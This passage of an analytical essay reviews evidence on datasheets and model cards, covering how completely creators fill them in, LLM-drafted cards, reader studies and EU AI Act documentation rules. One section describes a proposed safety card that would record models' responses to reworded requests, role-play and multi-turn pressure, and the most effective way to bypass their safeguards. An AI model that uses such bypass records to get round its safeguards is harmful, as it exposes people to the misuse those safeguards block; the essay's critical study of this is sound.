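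The MIAP card's list of unsafe uses is a better compromise. Each entry is a short tag that a program can search, but a person judged the use unsafe, and the reason is next to the tag. A loading program could display the list before downloading the dataset, so that developers who never visit the dataset's page would still see the creator's warnings.

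## Whether creators fill the templates in

Supporters of datasheets, model cards and the other templates make much the same argument, and it has five premises:

1. The creators of a dataset or model know the facts that other people need.
2. They write those facts down fully and truthfully.
3. Readers find the document and understand it.
4. Readers then make different decisions.
5. Those decisions reduce misuse.

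The argument could be weak even if each premise is mostly true. If every step worked four times out of five, the whole chain would work about one time in three. But writing a document could still do some good if nobody reads it, because it may make creators think, as Gebru and colleagues hope.

Studies of what creators know and what they write down mostly rely on public documents, because anyone can count the blank fields.

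### What public model cards contain

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, which is 42.8%, although the paper's main text gives 44.2%. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so people who downloaded a model usually got some kind of card with it.

The researchers then used software to look for keywords belonging to each section that Hugging Face recommends:

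| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Creators described how they had trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Only about 7% of all models on the site, including those with no card, had a section on limitations. Searching for keywords is a crude test, since a creator may report results under an unusual heading. The sections that did exist could also leave out important information. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses mentioned any use to avoid, and the evaluation sections tended to give one overall score with no breakdown by group. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section was falling as the site grew.

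Cards in later samples look more complete, mainly because the samples are smaller and more selective. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards from Hugging Face. Over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings.

Even the best cards have gaps. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, researchers started with the 1,000 most popular models on the site. They kept only original models with English cards of at least 1,000 words and took one from each organisation, which left 48. They sorted the text under the headings Mitchell and colleagues proposed. All 48 cards described the model's main uses, but 19 had nothing on out-of-scope uses and 44 had no results for combinations of groups. Some of these blanks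 are reasonable. One of the models, for example, forecasts time series and has no groups of people to compare. But reporting results for combinations of groups was a main purpose of the original model card.

### Dataset cards

Popularity is linked to complete documentation at least as strongly for datasets. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the cards' text.

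In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) compared 6,481 data cards with 123,013 model cards, all from projects with a research paper. They used a language model to sort each card's text into standard fields, then scored how many fields each card filled. Data cards were substantially more complete than model cards. Text-generation models were by far the most common type of model, but their cards tended to be less complete. Cards for datasets labelled by crowdworkers also tended to be less complete than those for other datasets, so the details that CrowdWorkSheets covers are probably missing for the datasets where readers most need them.

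### Two million models and a blank form

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that 753,881 of the 2,305,649 models on Hugging Face had no card as of 22 December 2025. About two-thirds had one, up from 43% in 2022.

The words in those cards suggest otherwise. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in about 1.6 million files, excluding common ones such as "the". The most frequent were "information" and "needed", and Hugging Face's blank template marks each unanswered field "More Information Needed". "Optional", "mixed" and "precision" also rank near the top, and all three appear in the blank template. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that "mixed precision", a way of saving memory during training, reflects creators' attention to specific technical details. A simpler explanation is that many people uploaded the template without filling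 it in.

Their counts contain errors. The list of words that supposedly appear in no card includes "which" and "available". But that kind of error would not put "needed" at the top. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues also cite an analysis of two million models that found that documentation got worse as cards became more templated and automated.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz also compared cards with draft documentation templates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used a very lenient test, in which a card passed if at least one of its headings matched part of a heading in the draft. For the model template, 21 of 39 cards for the most popular models passed, as did 32 of 92 for less popular ones. A card that fails may contain the right information under other headings, but a program that searches by standard heading would not find it.

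### What the largest companies disclose

Large AI companies have the staff to write long documents, so any items they leave blank are more likely to be deliberate omissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects. A company gets credit for disclosing enough about an item in any public document, so the index covers much more than model cards.

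For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies for reports. Seven of the 13 companies it scored submitted one. The team compiled reports for the other six, using AI agents to search for information and checking the results by hand.

| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
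| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. The index assessed models that newer ones have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

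The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The changes are hard to interpret because the method also changed each time. In 2024 the team began asking companies for reports, and many published new information in them. In 2025 it rewrote the indicators and added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell at six companies that had taken part the year before, by 2 points at Amazon and 37 at Mistral. Some of the decline is certainly real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

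The 2024 reports are also good evidence that companies know more than they publish. When the team asked, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They evidently already had this information or could easily find it.

### Whether the answers are true

A completed field can still be wrong. To check a claimed test score, an outsider has to repeat the test, which usually requires the company's prompts and code. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little to make this possible, and Dhar and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini Flash 2.0.

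Even a reproducible score may overstate a model's ability if its training data included the test questions. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports contradictions between creators' own documents that turned up during tests of its software. For the language model BLOOM, a technical file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 tokens, while its research paper gives 250,680. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, its research paper describes audio input with 80 frequency channels, but the model's settings specify 128. A developer who prepares audio with 80 channels will find the mistake quickly because the program won't run, but a creator's mistake about who consented to the use of their data causes no such failure.

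Selective answers are harder to detect than wrong ones. The same paper cites interviews by Nunes and colleagues in which developers chose which ethical issues to document. A reader of the finished card could not tell which issues they had left out.

Researchers have counted blank fields in over a hundred thousand cards, but they have checked far fewer answers for accuracy. There is strong evidence that creators don't fill in the templates completely, but much less evidence about how often what they write is false.

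### Why creators leave blanks

The obvious explanation is lack of time. A Hugging Face employee who wrote 42 detailed cards for Liang and colleagues spent about 40 minutes on each, and the cards averaged nearly 600 words. Forty minutes is not long for a popular model, but it is for someone who uploads dozens of small experiments. The employee had not made the models and ran no new tests on them. A card with error rates for each group would take much longer.

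Lack of knowledge is probably the larger obstacle for individuals. In a study of its own users, Hugging Face found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. A creator can copy the training settings from a file, but has to find out how a model fails before describing it. Many people on the site also adapt models that others made and may know nothing about the original training data.

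Companies have legal reasons to disclose little. If a company lists its data sources, copyright holders can see whether their work was used and decide whether to sue. Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, and noted that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Gebru and colleagues had already dropped direct questions about legal compliance from their datasheet template after lawyers objected.

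Trade secrets are another likely reason, though outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies. Companies that release a model for anyone to download still have an incentive for secrecy, because a competitor who has the finished model may still want to know how it was made. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released models this way and averaged only 30 points.

Finally, there is little reward for being thorough. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, led by IBM, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits what IBM's researchers expected in 2018, that customers would come to demand FactSheets. However, Amazon's AI business also focuses on businesses,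 and its score was much lower.

### A trial of the reward

For a creator on Hugging Face, the natural reward for writing a model card would be more downloads. Liang and colleagues used the employee's 42 cards to test whether adding a card increases downloads. They chose models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card or one of at most 100 words. They added 26 of the new cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

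The new cards made no difference in the first batch, where downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the first batch is not convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after each batch, and the comparison models were included to account for such events. The successful batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the increase.

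Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that, in two varied samples, models whose cards shared more words with NIST's draft templates tended to have more downloads, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Among the most popular models, the correlation was −0.04. These results don't establish whether better cards lead to more downloads, because well-funded teams may produce both better models and better cards.

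Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's quality, because cards are partly meant to discourage some uses of a model. A good card for a face-analysis model, for example, should convince some developers not to use it. If creators write cards to attract downloads, they have a reason to describe the model's strengths at length and keep the warnings short.

### Prompting creators while they work

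Another approach is to make the template harder to ignore. Bhat and colleagues (2023) built DocML, a tool that works inside computational notebooks, the documents in which many data scientists write and run their code. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes the tool as helping data scientists produce the main sections of a model card and nudging them to complete sections they tend to skip, especially those about ethics. In a laboratory study, Bhat and colleagues found that DocML improved the quality of documentation.

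It is sensible to remind data scientists about documentation while they work, because someone who has just removed half the examples still remembers why. But people in a laboratory study know that researchers are interested in their documentation, so they may respond to reminders more than they would at work. A developer with a deadline can dismiss a reminder as easily as leave a field blank, and can't report results if nobody ran the test.

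Software is better at filling in facts it can measure. In Liang and colleagues' study, 639 of the 32,111 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and a model-building tool had apparently written 542 of those sections automatically. Without such tools, only 97 cards would have had one.

### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can now draft the whole document. MCGenie, described in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, is the simplest of three systems from 2026. It gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the files published with a model, any research paper about the model, and a blank template. Gemini must cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it finds nothing.

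The researchers tested it on the 48 well-documented models after removing their existing cards. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards entirely correct, and the others had one to three faulty sections each. One of the two main jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and the researchers did not check the faults by hand. About 60% of the faults were statements that didn't match the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were guesses, as when Gemini inferred one model's language specialisation from its name.

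The blank fields are more informative than the overall score:

| Heading | Blank in the 48 original cards | Blank in the 48 generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of training data | 20 | 7 |
| Preparation of evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

Gemini found many technical details that the creators had published elsewhere and left out of their cards. But it often found nothing about caveats, recommendations or even which datasets the creators had used. In those cases the original card was probably the only one of the files that contained the information, so readers might never have learned it if the creators had relied on MCGenie from the start.

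The researchers also measured how similar each generated card was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.9, but this is inflated because some of the highest scores were for sections that were usually blank in both versions.

Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built AdaQE-CG, which searches more persistently. For each field, a language model retrieves relevant passages from the paper and the Hugging Face page, writes an answer, and checks what is still missing. It then rewrites its question and searches again. It stops when the answer seems complete, when two rounds in a row add little, or after ten rounds.

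If a field is still empty, AdaQE-CG looks for up to ten similar models or datasets with good cards and uses their cards to write an answer. It never copies facts such as the developer's name, but it may infer a model's intended uses and limitations. This is a serious mistake, because a reader who sees a blank under "limitations" can guess that nobody checked. A plausible paragraph adapted from other models' cards removes that clue, even though the creator may never have tested for any of the problems it lists.

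Zhang, Sattari and colleagues report that their system surpasses human-written data cards, but that result comes from two language models acting as judges. The models gave the system's cards average scores of 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both gave an average of 4.31 to cards that students had prepared for the study. Two other groups of students preferred the human-written cards, by 3.59 to 3.34 and by 3.70 to 2.74. The student judges also agreed with each other more closely than the language models did, so their judgment seems more reliable.

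*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 2,541 projects, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Several language models wrote the reference cards from all three sources. One model rated how relevant each passage was to each field, three small models wrote separate drafts, and a larger model merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. The systems under test write the same card from the paper alone. Their scores depend on how many of the reference card's fields they fill, how closely their wording matches the reference card's, and how three language models rate the content.

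The best system, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, left out about 21% of the fields in model cards and 30% in data cards. On average, the systems filled in more than 70% of the fields on subjects such as model details, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance. Similarity of wording was a poor guide to quality, because a system could score well by copying sentences from the paper.

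The winning model had an advantage, since the researchers had also used it to select the passages for the reference cards. Because language models wrote those cards, a system can score perfectly by reproducing their mistakes. Two human experts rated a sample of 100. One gave the two versions of the reference cards an average of about 4.4 out of 5, and the other about 3.7.

Newer language models would probably misquote fewer sources than the ones in these studies, but they would face the same gaps in those sources.

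### Is the writing itself the benefit?

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating documentation because it would let creators skip the thinking. This objection is weak for the 753,881 models without a card, because a generated card would not replace any thinking and its technical details could save readers some time. The same is probably true of the many cards that still consist of "More Information Needed".

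The objection is much stronger for a team that is about to collect data, because its members can still change their plans, and a draft that software compiles from the finished paper comes too late to help. If software had drafted the card for Pushkarna and colleagues' translation team, it would probably have described the original selection of biographies in fluent prose, and the team might have approved it.

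Researchers could run a fair test without much difficulty by asking some teams to write their own datasheets and others to edit a generated draft, then comparing how many in each group changed anything about their data.

Until somebody does this, it seems sensible to treat generated cards as drafts for people to check, as Zhang, Li and colleagues recommend.

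## Whether readers understand the documents and act on them

A complete and truthful datasheet is no use to a developer who never opens it, misreads it or ignores it. People often run together four different effects that a document might have on its readers. Suppose a developer wants to build a face-recognition system for a shop and finds Labeled Faces in the Wild:

- **Noticing:** the developer sees that 83.5% of the people in the photographs are White.
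- **Understanding:** the developer works out that the system may misidentify more of the shop's other customers.
- **Choosing differently:** the developer uses other data or turns down the job.
- **Preventing harm:** a customer avoids a false accusation of theft.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. The developer may understand the problem but have no better data, or may switch to a dataset with the same fault. Researchers have studied noticing and understanding in small groups. There is less evidence on choices, and the studies below did not measure harm.

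### Noticing a problem

In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems. The experiment appeared as a paper in 2021. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it. Boyd gave them an imaginary job for a chain of jewellery stores that wanted software to detect faces and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Boyd also gave them 171 photographs, chosen so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white.

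Boyd randomly selected 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It stated that the data was heavily male and white, and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions, the last of which was directly about ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
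|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The result favours datasheets, but the groups were so small that it could be due to chance. If the same 11 people would have spoken up unprompted with or without a datasheet, random assignment would still put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Of the seven who spoke up in that group, only four raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, and the other three were looking at the photographs or the job description.

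Still, the datasheet seemed to help in the way its designers hoped. One participant began to worry about bias while reading how the creators had sampled the photographs, even though that passage did not mention ethics. Bender and Friedman had predicted that a plain description of the data could have this effect.

Boyd acknowledges that both groups may have noticed problems equally often, and that the datasheet may only have made people think ethics was relevant enough to mention. That would still be useful, since colleagues can't discuss a concern that nobody raises. But asking people directly may take less effort. By the end of the interview, every participant had raised an issue except one, who had a datasheet but hadn't opened it.

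### Understanding what the document means

Participants with a datasheet did most of their reasoning about ethical problems while it was on the screen. One skimmed it and joked that much of it was irrelevant to the task, then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's possible effects on the people in it and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Three participants without a datasheet also reasoned aloud about these problems, two of them for more than seven minutes. They drew on what they already knew, including Joy Buolamwini's work on face recognition. A datasheet may therefore help most when a reader hasn't heard of the problem before.

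Model cards worked less well for less specialised readers. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Half rarely or never wrote code. The analysts read the Hugging Face card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative, then explored an interactive version of the card.

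Almost half of the readers could not correctly explain what the model did from the ordinary card. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but didn't know what answers it would give, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three others answered correctly but weren't confident. The card was harder than most because the model was adapted from another and readers had to combine information from two cards. But adapted models are common on Hugging Face, so many readers face the same difficulty.

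In the interactive version, readers could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answers and see its accuracy for different groups. Eighteen of the 20 readers found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card. The comparison was not entirely fair, since they always saw the ordinary card first and got a demonstration of the interactive one. Many of the improvements they liked, such as highlighted key words, bullet points, definitions and warnings, were not interactive, and creators could add them to an ordinary card with little work.

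Neither version of the card explained ethical risks well. One analyst asked how they would know which uses were unintended. Another thought "bias" was a technical term for how a model fits its data, unrelated to discrimination. The interactive card offered example sentences about sensitive subjects, but only four analysts said these could stimulate discussion. In earlier interviews with ten experts, many objected that the original card called the model's training data "fairly neutral" without explaining what that meant.

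One reason may be that creators find it hard to imagine an outsider reading their work. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a large technology company and asked them to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The participants often struggled to provide what someone unfamiliar with the data would need, and they failed to connect the questions with possible harms. Their usual notes were more about whether the company had approved a dataset for a purpose than about what might go wrong.

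Several participants thought the code that produced a dataset was its best documentation. That makes sense for colleagues who can read the code, and all but two participants had chosen datasets that stayed inside the company, but it would not help a customer who never sees the code. Heger and colleagues caution that their study was not an evaluation of datasheets, because they gave participants all the questions at once, without the advice on when to answer each.

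*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, which similarly reported that documentation for public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

### Turning the text into requirements

Engineers also need to write requirements, statements of what a component must do, so that they can later test the component against them. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) examined whether documentation contains information useful for writing requirements. They looked for high-quality examples and chose ten model cards and ten datasheets, including the card for Llama 2 and the film-review datasheet by Gebru and colleagues.

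The researchers judged 83% of the sentences in the average model card, and 88% in the average datasheet, to be relevant to requirements. They then tried to rewrite the relevant sentences in three standard formats:

| Format | How it works | Share of relevant material captured |
|---|---|---|
| EARS | A few sentence patterns, all using "shall" | 37% to 79%, depending on the document |
| Rupp's template | More patterns, which also allow "should" and "may" | 41% to 80% |
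| Volere | A longer form with room for risks, dependencies and open issues | All of it, though often as background rather than requirements |

EARS and Rupp's template both handled limitations badly. The Llama 2 card, for example, discloses that testing covered only English. An engineer could rewrite this as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages", but that no longer warns readers about the gap in testing. A team that used one of these formats could therefore carry over a model's abilities and leave out its weaknesses.

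The high percentages are less impressive than they look, because Peng and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if it described almost any ability, limitation, condition of use or test. They also turned some descriptions into requirements just by changing the verb. One card described a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and they rewrote this as a requirement that the model "shall" have 1.3 billion parameters, which no customer is likely to need. A hospital's requirements should come from its patients and staff, and the card should help engineers check whether a model meets them.

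The study shows that good documents contain plenty of usable information. Because the researchers did the rewriting themselves, it doesn't show that an engineering team with a deadline would extract that information or build better software as a result.

### Choosing differently

Boyd's experiment offers a little evidence about how datasheets affect choices, because participants had to plan what they would do next. Four suggested replacing the photographs with a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. But one participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

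People who noticed the imbalance in the photographs still had to work out how to fix it. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people. The one without a datasheet planned to automate the process, while the one with a datasheet decided it was probably a bad idea because facial features differ too. Participants also disagreed about what a balanced dataset would look like. Some wanted it to match the stores' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted similar accuracy for each group. One person with a datasheet argued that missing a thief would be worse than wrongly flagging an innocent customer. People would still have to decide whose interests matter most, even with the facts a datasheet can provide.

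Heger and colleagues learned in interviews that one team began writing its own datasheets after having trouble with a model developed from data of undocumented origin. A team member described the data as very useful yet useless, purely because it had no documentation.

Evidence from downloads is much larger in scale but harder to interpret. *Learning From the Best* examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded tenth had longer cards, more code examples and more links to research papers and source code than the bottom 80%. This doesn't establish that the cards attracted users, and the earlier download trial on the same site gave mixed results. Download counts also include automatic retrievals by software, which may happen without anyone reading the card.

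Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related words in its card. They looked only at the 500 most downloaded models, so their result doesn't contradict the larger study. Users may well appreciate a working code example more than a list of risks.

Choosing between datasets is also hard when their documents cover different things. *TEDI* (2025) proposes 143 specific questions whose answers readers can verify, and applies them to more than 100 datasets that combine types of data, such as images and text. This makes ethical differences easier to compare. But a developer still has to care enough about those differences to give up a larger or more convenient dataset.

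### Do adapters of open-weight models get what they need?

Creators lose control of an open-weight model once people download it, so its documentation matters more than a hosted model's. Chae and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that current model cards don't give enough information to the people who adapt these models.

The evidence comes from the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0.

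The researchers also searched the cards for words linked to particular risks. The two most common categories were information security, with terms found in the documentation of 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with terms found in 256. This is surprising for a site full of small language models. It probably happened because both word lists include "capabilities", so a card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count towards both categories. The true coverage of these risks is probably much lower, which would strengthen the case that the cards are inadequate.

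Chae and colleagues want their safety card and binding licence to be consistent with a third document, a standard use policy. On the card, creators would report how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, fictional role-play and pressure over several conversation turns. They would also report whether further training can remove its safeguards. Anyone who adapted the model would have to retest it and update or replace the card, because safety does not automatically carry over.

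The best reply is that more disclosure may not inform anyone. The position paper cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that compulsory notices often fail to help people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues answer that the people who adapt models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is probably true of people who can retrain a language model. It is less convincing for the many who install a finished model with a few clicks, given how many of the analysts Crisan and colleagues interviewed couldn't say what a simple model did.

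The proposed safety card is also very long, with dozens of boxes and blank fields, although its designers warn against overloading readers. One field asks for the most effective method of bypassing the model's safeguards. A careful developer could use the answer to test an adapted version of the model, but it would be just as helpful to somebody planning to misuse the model, and the warnings would be unlikely to deter them.

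The most valuable part of the proposal is the record of other models' influence. A developer can test how a model responds to harmful requests, but usually can't discover how other models influenced it. Only the creator can provide that record, and it would fit in a few lines.

### Preventing harm

Measuring whether a document prevents harm is much harder than measuring whether someone understands it. Boyd's participants never built the jewellery stores' system, and the analysts never deployed the text classifier. Chae and colleagues list the effect of their proposals on misuse as an open question. They suggest comparing misuse over several years among models with better and worse documentation, and running controlled experiments on developers. They expect cause and effect to be difficult to establish, as it was with the download figures.

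The evidence for public audits is better. Crisan and colleagues cite research that found audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. That comparison helps separate the audits' effect from general improvements in the industry. A similar study of model cards would need someone independent to measure errors in the products of creators who publish cards and of comparable creators who don't, both before and after the cards are published.

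### Trust that a card hasn't earned

A document could make things worse if its existence reassures people more than its contents justify. One of Boyd's participants took the datasheet as a sign that somebody had already raised the concerns about the data. An analyst in the study by Crisan and colleagues saw that the interactive card covered legally protected groups and felt that "things are headed in the right direction". Neither reaction depended on what the documents reported. Two other analysts warned that more guidance about ethics could create a false sense of security.

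*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes controlled experiments showing that explanations can lead people to rely more on AI advice without making better decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. These experiments were not about model cards, but a card full of tables might well have the same effect on someone who doesn't read the tables.

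Defenders of documentation reply that a public claim gives critics something to check. If a vendor publishes an error rate of 2% for darker-skinned women, a researcher can test it and embarrass the vendor if the figure is wrong. Critics have also used published cards to find weaknesses in the tests themselves, as Jigsaw's researchers did with pinned AUC.

Outsiders can check error rates on a model they can use, but they can rarely check claims about consent or private training data. The critic who finds a mistake is also seldom the busy developer who trusted the card, and the correction may never reach that developer. Critics can also find problems without a card, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

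However, documentation doesn't always create unearned trust. The participant whom the datasheet had reassured later examined it critically and spent over nine minutes on the ethical problems, longer than anyone else in the experiment. Another analyst liked the interactive card because they could check for themselves whether the model worked instead of relying on the developer's claims. Creators of ordinary cards could encourage the same caution by putting untested groups and known failures near the top, since readers are less likely to mistake "not tested on children" for an endorsement than a general promise that the creator takes bias seriously.

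## How laws and standards have adopted the templates

The 2018 templates were voluntary, and creators often left large parts of them blank. Governments have since written similar forms into laws, purchasing rules and draft standards. These official forms usually keep the descriptive headings, but several leave out the separate results for each group of people that model cards were invented to report.

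### From research papers to a shared list

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, began combining the templates in 2019 in a project called ABOUT ML. Its *ABOUT ML Reference Document* collects questions from datasheets, data statements, the Dataset Nutrition Label, FactSheets and model cards, and sorts them by stage of work. Under model specifications, for example, it lists IBM's question about a service's intended use beside the model card's entry on out-of-scope uses.

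Its writers were already worried that companies might misuse such a list. Disclosures could become like terms of service, which are often so cumbersome that they protect the company without informing anyone. A company could also hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. The writers cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. They advised companies to use documentation mainly to make developers think, and to write different documents for different readers, since a page that suits a consumer won't help an auditor.

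ABOUT ML is voluntary, and nobody checks whether a company follows it.

### The EU's files on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams, decides who gets a loan or sorts CVs, which would have included Amazon's abandoned résumé tool.

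Annex IV of the Act lists what the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must document, and is the closest any of these laws comes to the original templates. It calls for "datasheets" that describe the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The provider must also record the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for, as on a model card, and keep signed and dated test reports.

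The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to the authorities when they ask, but the public never sees it. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without certification by an outside body. Organisations that use the system get a shorter document, the instructions for use, which covers the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its deadline generally needs no file unless its design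 later changes significantly, so some older hiring tools may never have one.

### The form for general-purpose models

Makers of general-purpose models must follow two more annexes. Annex XI lists what they must be ready to give regulators, and Annex XII lists what they must give "downstream providers", the companies that build products on their models. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, combines both lists in a single form. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to completing this documentation and keeping it up to date.

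Signing the code is optional, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the annexes some other way. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

The table compares the *Model Documentation Form* with the datasheet and the model card.

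| Field in the original templates | What happened to it in the EU form |
|---|---|
| Model details | Kept and expanded, with the model's architecture, size, licence and release dates |
| Intended use | Kept, with the company's acceptable use policy |
| Out-of-scope use | Kept only as restrictions the company imposes, with no field for uses at which the model performs badly |
| Factors, and results by group | Dropped |
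| Metrics and overall test results | Dropped for ordinary models. Makers of the most powerful models report these separately |
| Ethical considerations | Dropped, apart from measures to detect biased or unsuitable data |
| Composition of the data | Kept, with type, amount and main characteristics |
| Collection of the data | Kept, with sources and methods of selection |
| Consent, and annotators' pay | Dropped |
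| No equivalent | Added: computing power, energy use, training time, and the hardware and software needed to run the model |

A company could therefore complete the whole form without revealing how often its model is wrong. One reason for this gap is that the form covers models with no fixed list of uses, so nobody can specify in advance which groups the results should be broken down by. But the form could at least have included a field for results by language, which matter for nearly every use of a language model.

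The form also has separate parts for different readers. Companies must give downstream providers their part without waiting for a request. They give the rest only to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, or to national authorities through that office, and only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose. For example, a software firm might use another company's model to build a tool that summarises patients' notes. Annex XII entitles the firm to know the type and source of the training data, but not the amount or how the model's maker looked for bias. The firm needs the information about bias more urgently than a regulator in Brussels does. It can ask for more information about the model's capabilities and limitations, but it has to know what to ask for.

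Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from both annexes unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The people who depend most on documentation are often those who adapt open models, and the law doesn't require this form of documentation for many of those models.

### The public summary of training data

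Every maker of a general-purpose model, even an open one, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is partly meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights. More than 430 people and organisations responded to the consultation on the summary.

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with the company, the model, and the type and amount of data. It then covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, users' data, and synthetic (software-generated) data. The last part covers data processing, including how the company respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

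The template requires fairly detailed disclosure about websites. A company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each, though smaller companies can list fewer. A newspaper may find its own domain on the list, but a novelist whose book was one of millions on a large site can learn only that the company scraped that site.

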